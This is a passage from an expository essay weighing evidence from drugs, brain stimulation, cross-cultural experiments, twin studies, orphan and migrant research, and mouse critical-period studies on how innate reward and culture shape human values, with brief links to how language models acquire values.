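The drugs may affect other rewards too. Christian Hendershot and others (2025) gave semaglutide or a placebo to 48 adults with alcohol use disorder for nine weeks. The semaglutide group craved alcohol less and drank less in a laboratory session. Outside the laboratory, they had fewer drinks on the days they drank but drank on about as many days as before. An earlier trial of exenatide, a related drug, in 127 people found no significant overall reduction in heavy drinking. The evidence for an effect on alcohol is therefore promising but limited. Nausea and fullness could also explain part of what GLP-1 drugs do, without any change in how rewarding food or drink is.

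People usually take these drugs because they already want to eat less. The altered drive then brings their behaviour into line with their considered values. The placebo group presumably had much the same values and advice, but lost far less weight.

Puberty changes drives on a schedule the genome largely sets. Chen and Macosko compare it to changing the variables in a program, because it alters the relative strength of innate drives without the brain having to relearn them from scratch. But teenagers are also learning a great deal, so puberty is a poor test of what happens when only the drives change. An experiment on adults is a better test. Joel Finkelstein and others (2013) suppressed testosterone in healthy men aged 20 to 50, then replaced it at various doses for 16 weeks. The lower the dose, the more the men's sexual desire declined, although they hadn't forgotten anything about sex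 or the people they were attracted to.

Electrodes can act much faster. Chen and Macosko mention patients who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated parts of the midbrain or hypothalamus. In 1999, Boulos-Paul Bejjani and others reported that a woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression began to cry and say she no longer wanted to live during stimulation. The feeling disappeared within about 90 seconds after the doctors switched off the current. This shows how quickly a person's attitude to everything she knows can change. However, it's a single case, and her mood changed, which isn't the same as a change in reward.

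### Values that survive as regret

MDedge also describes a smaller study in which the neurologist Howard Weiss and colleagues looked for impulse-control disorders in 165 people with Parkinson's. One patient, a churchgoer, said she didn't believe in gambling. When the researchers asked about lottery tickets, she admitted spending $200 a week on them and compared them to a magnet she couldn't resist.

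Her disapproval of gambling had apparently survived the change in her behaviour, which gives some support to the swamping reading. If reward determined what people care about, she should have come to approve of gambling. But it's hard to know how typical she is. Laura Boylan, who wrote an editorial on the French study, said that some patients may be ashamed to tell their doctors, while others may not consider the behaviour a problem. Shame also isn't quite the same as regret, since someone can be ashamed of being caught doing something they enjoy and intend to continue.

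How doctors define these disorders also affects the answer. Psychiatric Times explains that the behaviour counts as a disorder when it causes distress or interferes with a person's work or social life. A patient who takes up a new pursuit, enjoys it and can afford it may never be counted, although this would be the most complete change of values. There also seem to be many milder cases. In *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease and RBD*, researchers interviewed patients whose questionnaires had suggested a problem. Only 10% met the criteria for a disorder, but another 33% had weaker symptoms.

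Regret is easier to document in addiction. Geoffrey Fong and others (2004) surveyed more than 8,000 smokers in four countries, and about 90% said they wouldn't start if they had their lives over again. Nearly all of them knew that smoking was harmful, yet they still smoked. Animal experiments suggest how this could happen. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes how amphetamine, or lasting brain changes from earlier drug use, can make a rat want sugar more when it meets a cue it has learned to connect with sugar, even if it hasn't learned that the sugar is any better. In the same way, a smoker could feel a stronger urge at the sight of a cigarette without coming to think any better of smoking.

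The values people keep may still depend on reward. Agonists and nicotine probably leave much of the reward system working as before, including whatever makes other people's approval rewarding. If Byrnes is right about Approval Reward, the churchgoer may still disapprove of gambling because she still finds it rewarding to be someone her fellow churchgoers would respect. To test whether her disapproval depends on this reward, one would have to change her social drives and see whether the disapproval lasted.

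Surviving values often don't lead people to seek help, even though a patient who regrets gambling can ask a doctor to change the drug. Weiss and colleagues found 23 patients with a current or past disorder, and only 10 of the cases had been known before the study. In 12 cases, the crucial information came from a relative. One daughter reported that her father was spending large sums at the racetrack, but he told the researchers that he had no reason to go there because he didn't gamble.

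## Moral values across societies that share the same reward system

People everywhere start life with nearly the same drives, but they grow up with different languages, stories and rules. If V(R, E) again stands for the values that reward function R produces in environment E, comparing societies keeps R about the same and changes E, which is roughly the reverse of changing an adult's rewards with drugs or hormones.

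The reward system isn't exactly the same in every society. But Noah Rosenberg and others (2002) found that 93–95% of human genetic variation is between people in the same population, which makes large differences in drives between whole societies unlikely. Genes also can't explain how fast values have changed since the World Values Survey began in 1981, because natural selection can't do much in 40 years. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, report that 39% of Australians chose obedience as a quality that matters in a child when the survey first asked them, and only 18% did in the latest survey. In Pakistan the figure rose from 32% to 49%.

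Even very large differences in moral values between societies wouldn't show that reward has little influence. Chicks that imprint on different objects still share the drive that makes them follow those objects. Comparing societies can show how much values can vary under the same reward system, but not what people would value if they had a different one.

### Sharing money with strangers

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a first player who knew this would offer almost nothing. University students in rich countries typically offer 40–50%, which could mean that people have a fixed innate preference for fairness.

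Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In each one, anonymous pairs played once for at least a day's wage, 564 pairs in all. The average offer ranged from 26% to 58%, a much wider spread than among students. Five of the societies give an idea of the variety:

| Society | Average offer | Offers rejected |
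|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 |

More than three-quarters of the Machiguenga offers were below 30%, and recipients rarely rejected them. The Au rejected offers of more than half at about the same rate as offers of less than half. This makes sense because in much of New Guinea, accepting a large gift puts you in the giver's debt. Still, first players in all 15 societies usually offered far more than the smallest possible amount, so no society's behavior matched pure self-interest.

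*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, 2010) describes a second round with 2,148 people in 15 populations, five of which had also been in the first round. The researchers added the dictator game, in which the first player decides how much to give and the other has no say. Average gifts ranged from 26% to 47%, and were larger where people bought more of their food instead of growing, hunting or catching it. The share of calories bought accounted for 52% of the variation between the population averages. The statistical model predicts that gifts would be 17 percentage points larger if people bought all their food than if they bought none.

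Henrich explains the link between buying food and generosity by arguing that markets depend on norms for treating strangers fairly, and that people who grow up with those norms come to hold them as their own. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already deal fairly with strangers may attract more trade. The two New Guinea populations also gave more than their small share of bought food would predict. Still, instinct alone doesn't easily explain why generosity would vary so closely with how much of their food people buy. This is a problem for the well-known theory that people are kind to strangers because their instincts evolved in tiny groups where nearly everyone was a relative or someone they would meet again.

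Willingness to punish stinginess varied even more. In the researchers' model, people in a community of 50 would most often leave any offer unpunished, while people in a community of 5,000 would most often punish any offer below an equal split.

To find out when these differences appear, Bailey House and others (2013) offered children aged 3 to 14 in six societies a choice between one treat each for themselves and another child, or two for themselves and none for the other. Young children made similar choices in all six societies. In middle childhood, their choices began to diverge towards those of adults in their own society. When children could share without giving up a treat, sharing increased with age in all six societies and varied little between them.

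House and others (2020) studied eight societies and found a likely reason that sharing differs between them. Adults shared about as much as other people in their society said was right. At about the same age in every society, children became more responsive to a rule they had just heard in the experiment, and their own sharing began to differ between societies. The children apparently had in common a readiness to pick up the local rule. Byrnes would say that Approval Reward makes following the rule feel good. The experiments fit that explanation, but they didn't measure reward, and a child who simply learns what people usually do would behave the same way.

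### Harm by accident

Americans and Europeans usually judge a deliberate harm much more harshly than an accidental one, and many psychologists assumed that everyone does. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale. Participants heard short stories in which a man hit someone, poisoned a village well, took another person's bag or ate a forbidden food. In some versions he meant to do it or had a motive, and in others it was an accident or he had a reason not to do it. Participants then rated how bad the act was, how much punishment he deserved and what others would think of him.

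Overall, intention or motive multiplied the odds of a one-point harsher judgement by five. The factor was 20 for theft and seven for poisoning, but only 1.5 for the food taboo. Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. On the Fijian island of Yasawa and among the Himba of Namibia, it made no statistically significant difference overall. The study had only about 30 people per society, so it could easily have missed a modest effect in these two places, though it would almost certainly have detected one as large as in Los Angeles.

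In all ten societies, people largely forgave a man who hit someone in self-defence or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity or an honest mistake greatly reduced blame in Los Angeles but did not reduce it at all on Yasawa. No society accepted the excuse that the man sincerely believed hitting people was good for them.

Clark Barrett later argued against the most dramatic interpretation of these results. He and the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe point out in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) that the societies differed much more in how they judged particular acts than in how much weight they gave to intention overall. They discuss a survey of ethnographies that found that 16 of 38 societies had some rule that ignored intention, typically for killings. But Los Angeles has such rules too, since speeding is an offence there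 even if the driver didn't mean to speed. In another experiment they describe, reminding people on Yasawa to think about the character's thoughts changed their judgements more than it changed those of North Americans. The islanders can evidently take intentions into account, but they may not do so by default.

People in Madagascar judge some wrongs by intention and others regardless of it. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that people there expect incest to bring catastrophe on the whole community, even if the couple didn't know they were related. Barrett and Saxe note that if a neighbour killed a chicken, the same people would accept an apology and a replacement if it was an accident, but would call a village assembly if he did it on purpose. The ability to distinguish accident from intention is probably universal, but people seem to learn from their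 society when the distinction matters.

### What nearly everyone calls good

Researchers who look for moral agreement across societies find a lot of it. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse (2019) searched ethnographies of 60 societies for moral judgements of seven kinds of cooperation: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting other people's property. They found 962 judgements, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration because it showed the thief's bravery, which is also one of the seven.

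Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry (2024) built a dictionary of words for each of the seven values and had a computer count them in descriptions of 196 more societies, for a total of 256. They found most of the seven values in most of the societies, in every region of the world. This is weaker evidence than the first study, because counting words doesn't show whether people admire bravery or merely talk about it. Both studies also depend on what anthropologists chose to write down. And because both looked only for seven kinds of cooperation, they could not find values unrelated to it.

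*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports 70,000 responses to dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. In every country, people were more willing to divert a runaway trolley towards one person than to push one person into its path, but how willing they were varied a lot between countries.

People in different societies also generally condemn a wrong less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority says it was acceptable. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* found this pattern in a study of five small-scale and two large-scale societies, and presents it as what one would expect if moral judgement evolved to help people manage their relations with those around them. If that's right, people by default care about a small circle, and have to learn to care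 about strangers on another continent. That would fit with the finding that generosity to strangers varied with markets.

Societies agree much more on abstract moral questions than on specific ones. Deferring to superiors is one of Curry's seven near-universal goods, yet obedience in children, which is surely an example of it, is one of the values on which countries have moved furthest apart. Both findings can be true because almost everyone thinks obedience is sometimes good, but people disagree about who should obey whom and how much obedience matters compared with independence.

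The researchers' own values can also affect the measurement. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg ranked moral reasoning in stages, with abstract principles at the top. People from collectivist societies, who appeal to convention more often, tended to score lower. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* argues that the scale treated a Western style of justification as the most advanced, even though the other societies had equally sophisticated moralities built on different principles.

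### Differences between countries and within them

National averages make people in different countries look more different than they are. Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz (2011) analysed ratings of values from three large international surveys and found that most of the variation was between people in the same country. For a typical value, the country someone lived in accounted for about a tenth of the variation.

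If differences between countries make up exactly a tenth of the variation, the spread of individuals around their country's average is √(0.9/0.1) = 3 times the spread of the country averages. Two random people from the same country will typically differ three times as much as the averages of two random countries. This exaggerates the real disagreement among people in the same country, since some of the variation between individuals comes from careless answers or passing moods, which mostly cancel out in a national average. But the economic games show the same pattern. How much of their food people bought explained half of the variation between population averages in the dictator game, but a model that also included religion, age, income and several other factors explained only a tenth of the variation between individual gifts.

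Differences between countries account for much more than a tenth of the variation in some values, and these differences have grown. Jackson and Medvedev compared answers to 40 questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For 27 of the 40, the national averages had moved apart. The spread increased by 141% on whether homosexuality is ever justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia and by 42% on the importance of obedience in children. Most of the growth came from rich Western countries becoming more tolerant while views in much of the rest of the world stayed the same. The growth has since slowed, and disagreement within countries showed no general trend.

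Growing richer doesn't seem to have one fixed effect on values either. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened by half. Jackson and Medvedev don't claim that wealth caused either change. But if people with the same drives and similar incomes were bound to reach the same values, the two places should have converged.

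These surveys mostly ask about things people argue over. Nobody has bothered to ask 406,185 people whether it is good to help one's mother.

### Heritable values and the case against shard theory

Most of the variation is between people who share a culture, so it matters why they differ. Twin studies estimate how much of the difference is genetic. The heritability of a trait is

h² = genetic variance ÷ total variance

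Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half of those that vary. If upbringing makes both kinds of twin equally alike, any extra resemblance between identical twins comes from the other half of the genes, so in the simplest case

h² = 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

where r is the correlation between twins. Suppose identical twins' views on immigration correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4. Then h² is 0.4. Genes account for 40% of the variation, upbringing that the twins share accounts for 20%, and the remaining 40% comes from experiences they don't share and from errors of measurement. The method isn't perfect. For example, people tend to marry others with similar politics, which makes fraternal twins genetically more alike than the formula assumes and so leads it to underestimate heritability.

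Tinca Polderman and others (2015) combined studies of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million twin pairs and found an average heritability of 49%. Peter Hatemi and others (2014) pooled over 12,000 twin pairs from five democracies and found a genetic influence on every measure of political ideology they tried, except people's direct placement of themselves between left and right.

In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used such findings to attack shard theory, which he considered a new version of the blank slate. He read it as saying that everyone is born with the same few crude rewards and that experience shapes the rest. If so, family upbringing should explain much of the variation in values, and genes should matter less as people get older. Twin studies tend to find the opposite. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and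 Hatemi and others (2009) found that genes hardly affected political attitudes until early adulthood, around the time people leave home. Miller also cited brain scans that show genetic influence throughout the cortex, whereas shard theory holds that the cortex starts out largely random.

Miller's opponents accepted the data. Pope guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in people's values, and said that shard theory is about how genes have this effect. Turner pointed out that mathematical ability is heritable too, although evolution can't have encoded algebra in the genome. Genes could affect such traits by adjusting how fast some region of the cortex learns. They can also act through the body, as genes for height affect who plays basketball.

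Byrnes found the increase with age unsurprising. A girl whose drives incline her to like authority won't become an authoritarian child in a home where nobody has ever made a case for it. But as an adult she chooses her own friends, books and town, and if she comes across authoritarian ideas, they will appeal to her more than to most people. He admits he has no idea what kind of reward function would produce that inclination. He thinks the genome does determine the large-scale layout of the cortex, as a programmer determines the layers of a neural network whose connections still start out random.

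How strictly people follow a moral rule can be entirely heritable even if genes don't encode the rule. In a hypothetical case, one society forbids eating pork and another forbids eating dog. In both, people's strictness depends only on how easily they feel disgust, which is entirely genetic. Strictness is then 100% heritable in each society, yet no gene specifies pigs or dogs. A twin adopted into the other society would be just as strict about that society's rule.

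Miller was right that people don't all have the same reward function. If heritable differences in values come from differences in reward, then twin studies provide what the comparison of societies can't, because they vary R while E stays roughly the same. They show that modest innate differences have lasting effects on what adults care about, which would support the steering reading over the swamping one. But that is a large assumption, since nobody knows how much of the genetic effect acts through reward and how much through learning speed, intelligence or looks.

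Heritability can't show whether a trait that everyone shares is innate. The number of feet a person has is innate, but its heritability is close to zero, because nearly everyone has two and most of the exceptions are due to accidents. Similarly, a twin study would not detect a drive that was equally strong in everybody.

Twin studies can't detect the influence of a culture that all their participants share. They usually recruit within one country, so a finding that upbringing has little effect on values means only that growing up in one local family rather than another matters little. The twins might still have had different values if they had grown up in Pakistan instead of Australia. If a country made its schools and homes more alike, heritability would go up without any change in anyone's genes.

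### Culture comes from minds with the same drives

Societies may agree that people should help their relatives because everyone has an innate drive to do so, but children also hear this from their parents, who heard it from theirs. If people pick up most of their values from language, as Millidge thinks, each child could acquire this one through learning alone. Reward would still play a part, because earlier generations' drives made them want to express and repeat such values.

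A simple model shows how the two can mix. Let x be how strongly a society holds some norm, and r the strength that people's drives would favour. Each generation copies its elders but shifts slightly towards r:

x_new = x_old + k(r − x_old)

If k is 0.05, each generation keeps 95% of the gap it inherited between the norm and r, and anyone who studied a single lifetime would conclude that culture almost entirely determines the norm. But after 50 generations, or about 1,250 years, only 0.95^50 ≈ 8% of the original gap is left. Two societies that began with opposite norms would now mostly agree, though each new child would still have to learn nearly all of what the two societies agree on.

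Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky (2007) observed a similar effect in the laboratory. They taught people a relationship between two quantities, then used each person's answers to teach the next person. Within nine rounds, most chains of learners had settled on a simple upward line, even when they had started from a downward line or random points. This bias came from what people find natural to infer rather than what they find rewarding, but a small, steady push from reward should accumulate in the same way.

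The model leaves out a lot. The norm that people's drives favour probably depends on circumstances, so r may differ between a fishing village and a city. The recent divergence of national values shows that changes in circumstances can easily outpace slow convergence. Societies may also agree for reasons that have little to do with drives. They have borrowed norms from each other for thousands of years, and they all face similar problems. For example, a village where nobody returned favours or respected property wouldn't last long.

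Separating innate reward from inherited culture requires a case where culture doesn't teach the value in question. The Israeli kibbutzim came close. In these communal settlements, unrelated children grew up together in small groups, and nobody forbade them to marry each other later. Joseph Shepher (1971) looked at 2,769 marriages of people from kibbutzim and found only 14 between members of the same group. None of these couples had spent all of their first six years together. A crude innate rule that makes people lose sexual interest in whoever they grew up with could explain this. The rule would normally apply to brothers and sisters, but here it would have applied to unrelated children, just as a chick can imprint on a box. But when Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai (2009) interviewed people who had grown up this way, many remembered being attracted to members of their group, so social pressure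 may partly explain why so few married each other.

The kibbutzim also tried to loosen the bond between parents and children by having the children sleep in separate houses. Parents, including women who had grown up in those houses, pressed to have their children sleep at home, and by the end of the 1990s the practice had almost disappeared. Parental drives may have been stronger than the ideology, or kibbutz members may just have become more like other Israelis, whose children had always slept at home.

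The text that language models learn from has the same mixed origin. *The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020) tested a program that had learned only from human writing. The program judged an action by whether a question about it, such as whether one should kill people, more closely matched "Yes, I should" or "No, I should not." Its answers largely agreed with ordinary views of right and wrong. When the researchers trained it on books and news from different centuries, the answers changed with the period.

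A model trained on text can therefore pick up values that human drives helped to create, without having any of those drives. This makes the second step of the claim under test, that pretraining supplies something like human values, more plausible. But the success of pretraining is not evidence against the importance of reward, because the moral lessons in the text are good partly because many generations of people with a particular reward system wrote and repeated them. Beings with different drives would have written different texts, and a model trained on those texts would have learned their values equally well.

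The text used to pretrain language models isn't a fair sample of humanity. Mohammad Atari and others (2023) gave GPT models questions from the World Values Survey and found that the answers were closest to those of people in Western countries and less similar the more a culture differed from the United States. An American company had also trained those models further after pretraining, so the text may not be the only reason.

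### What shared drives leave open

There is strong evidence that people learn moral values. People with nearly the same drives disagree about how much to give a stranger, whether killing someone by accident is excusable, and whether children should obey, and some of these views have changed within one lifetime. The values of migrants and their children also often shift towards those of their new country. Genetic differences alone are very unlikely to explain all this.

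It's less certain that reward limits what societies can value. Almost every society has moral values about kinship, favours, bravery, rank and property, and no known society cares deeply about whether trees have an odd number of leaves. Innate drives are the most natural explanation, and the evidence from chicks and newborns shows that at least some drives of the right kind exist. But shared problems and shared history would produce many of the same values, and studying ordinary societies can't rule out these explanations, because people in all of them have the same innate drives.

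Moral values still vary in important ways within those limits. Abolitionists and slaveholders had the same reward system, and many slaveholders loved their children, kept their promises and gave to their church. They mostly shared the familiar moral themes, but they monstrously excluded the people they enslaved from their concern. A developer who copied human social drives exactly would still have to worry about what the AI learned to apply them to.

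## When in life values become fixed

Whether a prior or a reward signal wins depends partly on when each of them acts. Suppose that each experience moves a value by a fraction α of the distance towards whatever reward favours. After n experiences, the share of the original value that remains is

(1 − α)ⁿ

If α is 0.1, 50 experiences leave 0.5% of the original value. If α has dropped to 0.001 by the time the reward arrives, the same 50 experiences leave 95%. An early value could then persist despite a strong and detailed reward signal, just because it formed first.

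Someone who thinks pretrained values will survive reinforcement learning could accept that reward shapes children powerfully, but argue that pretraining is a language model's childhood and has already fixed its values by the time reinforcement learning starts. If α never drops, however, the last influence to act has the advantage, and in a language model that is usually reward.

### Telling a sensitive period from accumulated experience

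A sensitive period is a stage of life when an experience has a stronger effect than it would at other times. A critical period is a stricter case, in which the experience can no longer have that effect once the period ends. Imprinting is the classic example. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Psychedelic Drug MDMA May Reawaken ‘Critical Period’ in Brain* (2019) explains that a gosling with no mother around will bond with an object about 24 hours after hatching, but not at 48 hours.

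Sensitive periods are hard to identify in people because those who start something young have usually also done it for longer. The lasting effect of some kind of experience can be written as

effect = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

where x₁ is the amount of the experience in the first year of life, w₁ is how much that year counts, and so on. If experience merely accumulates, all the weights are equal. If there is a sensitive period, some years have larger weights than others. And if new experience overwrites old, the most recent years count most. To tell these apart, one has to compare equal amounts of experience at different ages, such as a year of neglect from birth and a year of neglect from the age of three.

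### Children who left Romanian institutions

The best evidence on early social experience in people comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2000, when Romania had many abandoned children in institutions and almost no foster care. *Psychiatric Outcomes in Young Children with a History of Institutionalization* (Bos, Zeanah and colleagues, 2011) describes how the researchers recruited foster parents for the study. They screened 187 children, excluded 51 for medical reasons, and randomly assigned half of the remaining 136 to foster care and half to care as usual. The children were 6 to 31 months old, and 22 months on average. The researchers promised that no child they had placed in foster care would go back to an institution, and they didn't stop the authorities from moving children in the other group to families.

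At the start, 19% of the institutionalized children were securely attached to their favourite caregiver, while 74% of children growing up with their own families in Bucharest were securely attached to their mothers. Secure attachment means roughly that a child seeks comfort from the caregiver and feels safe enough to explore when the caregiver is there. At 42 months, the figures were 49% for the foster care group, 18% for the care-as-usual group and 65% for the children who had never been in an institution. Because chance determined who got foster care, the gap between 49% and 18% is strong evidence that living with a foster family helped children become securely attached.

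Foster care helped with some problems much more than others. Many institutionalized children were withdrawn and didn't seek or respond to comfort. Those who went to foster families soon showed these signs no more than other children did, and moving before or after the age of two made no clear difference. They had apparently kept the capacity to form an attachment through up to two and a half years with little chance to use it.

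Foster care reduced indiscriminate friendliness less than it reduced withdrawal. When the children were 54 months old, a stranger came to the door and said, "Come with me. I have something to show you." Most of the care-as-usual children went with him, but almost none of the children who had always lived with families did. Caregivers' reports suggested that children placed in foster care before the age of two showed fewer signs of indiscriminate friendliness at 30 and 54 months, but not at 42 months or eight years.

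Other outcomes at first seemed to depend more clearly on age at placement. *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*, a review of the research, notes that more of the Bucharest children placed before 24 months became securely attached. Children placed earlier also had higher IQ scores. But when the Bucharest researchers pooled their follow-ups to age 18, they found that foster care still had benefits, while the added advantage of earlier placement had faded by adolescence. By then, whether a child had stayed with the same foster family mattered more.

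The follow-up at age 16 also fits poorly with the idea of an early cutoff. Hare, Psouni and colleagues (2025), in *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents*, asked 121 of the participants to make up stories from prompts, such as one about a child whose maths test had gone badly. They scored each story from 1 to 7 for how far it showed people noticing distress and helping with it. The average was 4.15 for teenagers who had never been in an institution and 3.69 for those who had. But the foster care group, at 3.79, did not score significantly higher than the care-as-usual group, at 3.60. The quality of care at 8 and 12 years predicted the scores, but its quality at 30 and 42 months did not.

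This looks more like overwriting than a sensitive period, but the researchers measured care differently at the later ages, which may have made the later measurements better predictors. The contrast between the two groups had also weakened by age 18, because all but 13 of the care-as-usual children had moved to a family.

### A possible cutoff at six months

The English and Romanian Adoptees study found a much clearer break. It followed 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania after the government fell in 1989, along with 52 children adopted within the UK. The Romanian children were up to 43 months old when they arrived. *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation* reports that most had entered institutions in the first weeks of life, so their families probably didn't give them up because of visible disabilities. *Do natural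 experiments have an important future* adds that almost no children had left care before the government fell, so adopters hadn't already taken the healthiest ones.

*Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* describes a step change at six months of institutional care. Children who had spent less time in institutions were largely unaffected, while those who had spent longer had much higher rates of problems. In their early twenties, the adoptees in the second group still had more autistic-type symptoms, poor attention, indiscriminate friendliness and emotional problems, although their earlier cognitive impairment had gone.

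If every month in an institution did the same damage, the risk should have risen steadily instead of jumping. A sensitive period that begins around six months could explain the jump, but so could damage that appears only once total neglect passes some threshold, whatever the child's age. The study can't distinguish these explanations, because children who entered near birth and left at 20 months had also spent about 20 months there, and no child first entered at age three.

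The Bucharest project has the same limitation, because it randomized which children went to foster care but not the age at which they went. Its results do count against a six-month deadline, since every child it placed was older than that and many still benefited a great deal. They can't show whether there is a later deadline, because all the children were placed before they turned three.

Both studies measured social and emotional capacities, which aren't the same as values. A four-year-old who walks off with a stranger lacks ordinary caution, but it would be odd to call that a view about strangers. The studies also compared children who'd had a family with children who hadn't, rather than children who had learned different values.

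In 1987, William Greenough and others distinguished two kinds of learning. In "experience-expectant" learning, the brain develops as though certain experiences are bound to come, such as seeing patterned light or having a caregiver. "Experience-dependent" learning stores what happens to a particular individual, such as hearing the local language's word for bread. Sensitive periods are easiest to explain for the first kind, because the brain could evolve to use experiences that reliably come at a certain age. Learning a religion or a view about obedience seems to be experience-dependent, so even if attachment had to form by a certain age, that would be weak evidence that values do too.

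### A closing window for social reward in mice

Experiments on mice test more directly whether reward itself loses its effect. In *Oxytocin-dependent reopening of a social reward learning critical period with MDMA*, Nardou, Lewis and colleagues (2019) kept each mouse with its cage mates for 24 hours on one type of bedding, then alone for 24 hours on another. They recorded how long the mouse chose to spend on each bedding before and after. A mouse that found company rewarding should come to prefer the bedding it had shared with its cage mates.

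Among male mice of 14 ages, the preference was strongest at 42 days, around sexual maturity, and had disappeared by 98 days, when a mouse is fully adult. Females followed a similar pattern. When the reward was cocaine instead of company, mice of 42 and 98 days learned equally well. So the adults had lost something specific to learning from social reward, not the general ability to learn from reward.

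A single dose of MDMA restored the social learning in adult mice, which formed the preference two days later, after the drug had cleared. The effect lasted at least two weeks and was gone by four, and it didn't occur in mice that were alone while on the drug. MDMA triggers the release of the hormone oxytocin, and blocking oxytocin's receptors prevented the effect.

In a follow-up, Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues (2023), in *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*, found that four other drugs did the same for different lengths of time:

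| Drug | How long adult mice could again learn from social reward |
|---|---|
| Ketamine | At least 2 days, but less than a week |
| Psilocybin | 2 weeks |
| LSD | 3 weeks |
| Ibogaine | At least 4 weeks |

The order matches how long each drug's immediate effects last in people. The drugs act on different receptors, but the researchers found shared changes in the activity of genes that affect the extracellular matrix, a mesh of molecules around brain cells. They suggest that loosening this mesh lets the connections between cells change again, and speculate that the same drugs might reopen other critical periods.

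These experiments avoid the main weakness of the Romanian studies, because every mouse got the same two days of training and only its age differed. If people have a similar period, values that depend on other people's company or approval could become harder to change in adulthood. But age explained only about 11% of the variation in the mice's scores in the second study's fitted curve. Both studies also came from the same laboratory.

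It's also unclear what changes when the critical period closes. In temporal-difference learning, a value changes by αδ, so an adult might learn less because the learning rate α is smaller for social cues, or because it enjoys its cage mates less, which would make the prediction error δ smaller. The second would be a scheduled change in the reward function, like the one at puberty, and wouldn't prevent the values the animal has already learned from changing. The experiments tested whether adults could acquire a new preference, not whether an old one resisted change.

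### Migrants who arrive young

Migration is something like an experiment on values, because it changes a person's culture at a known age. Benjamin Cheung, Maciej Chudek and Steven Heine (2011) surveyed more than 200 people who had moved from Hong Kong to Vancouver. People who had lived in Canada longer identified more strongly with Canadian culture, but only if they had arrived as children or young teenagers. Identification with Chinese culture didn't depend on age at arrival or time in Canada, so the younger arrivals had apparently taken on Canadian culture without giving up Chinese culture.

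The comparison of rates was necessary because

current age = age at arrival + years since arrival

Among 40-year-old immigrants to Canada, those who arrived at 10 have lived there for 30 years and those who arrived at 35 for five. If the first group identifies more strongly as Canadian, the cause could be their younger age at arrival or their longer stay. Cheung and colleagues instead asked how much each extra year in Canada adds to that identity for people who arrived at different ages, which is close to estimating the weights w directly.

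However, migrants who have spent the same number of years in Canada may have had different amounts of contact with Canadian culture. A child of eight goes to a Canadian school and has to make friends there, while a man of 45 may work and shop among other people from Hong Kong. Each extra year may count for more for the child because of this greater contact, rather than because the child's brain is more open to the culture. The survey also questioned people only once, so it compared different migrants instead of following the same ones. Identifying with a culture also isn't quite the same as holding its values, since someone can feel thoroughly Canadian and still agree with their parents about family duty.

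### Political attitudes after early adulthood

Political surveys that question the same people repeatedly can show when attitudes stop changing. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin (1989) analyzed three such surveys of Americans from the 1950s to 1980. They tested whether people are impressionable until their mid-twenties and change little after that, or become steadily more resistant to change as they age.

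Older people's answers are a misleading guide to this, because some people answer carelessly or misunderstand a question. In the simplest case,

correlation between two surveys = reliability × stability

where reliability is how well an answer reflects the person's attitude at the time, and stability is how well the attitude at one time predicts the later attitude. Suppose that young adults have a reliability of 0.7 and a stability of 0.8, and that people over 65 have a reliability of 0.6 and a stability of 0.95. The correlations are 0.56 and 0.57, almost the same, although the young changed their minds far more.

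Krosnick and Alwin separated real attitude change from measurement error. They found that attitudes were least stable in the youngest group, aged 18 to 25, and that stability then rose sharply and stayed high. The oldest people's answers varied more than those of middle-aged people, but this was because their answers contained more measurement error. The results favoured the impressionable years hypothesis, which holds that attitudes change most easily in early adulthood.

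Later research mostly supports the view that adults change little. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) examined answers to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour that an American survey asked the same people three times between 2006 and 2014. Most of the changes didn't last. People who gave a new answer in the second survey tended to move back towards their earlier answer in the third. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and on high-profile public issues.

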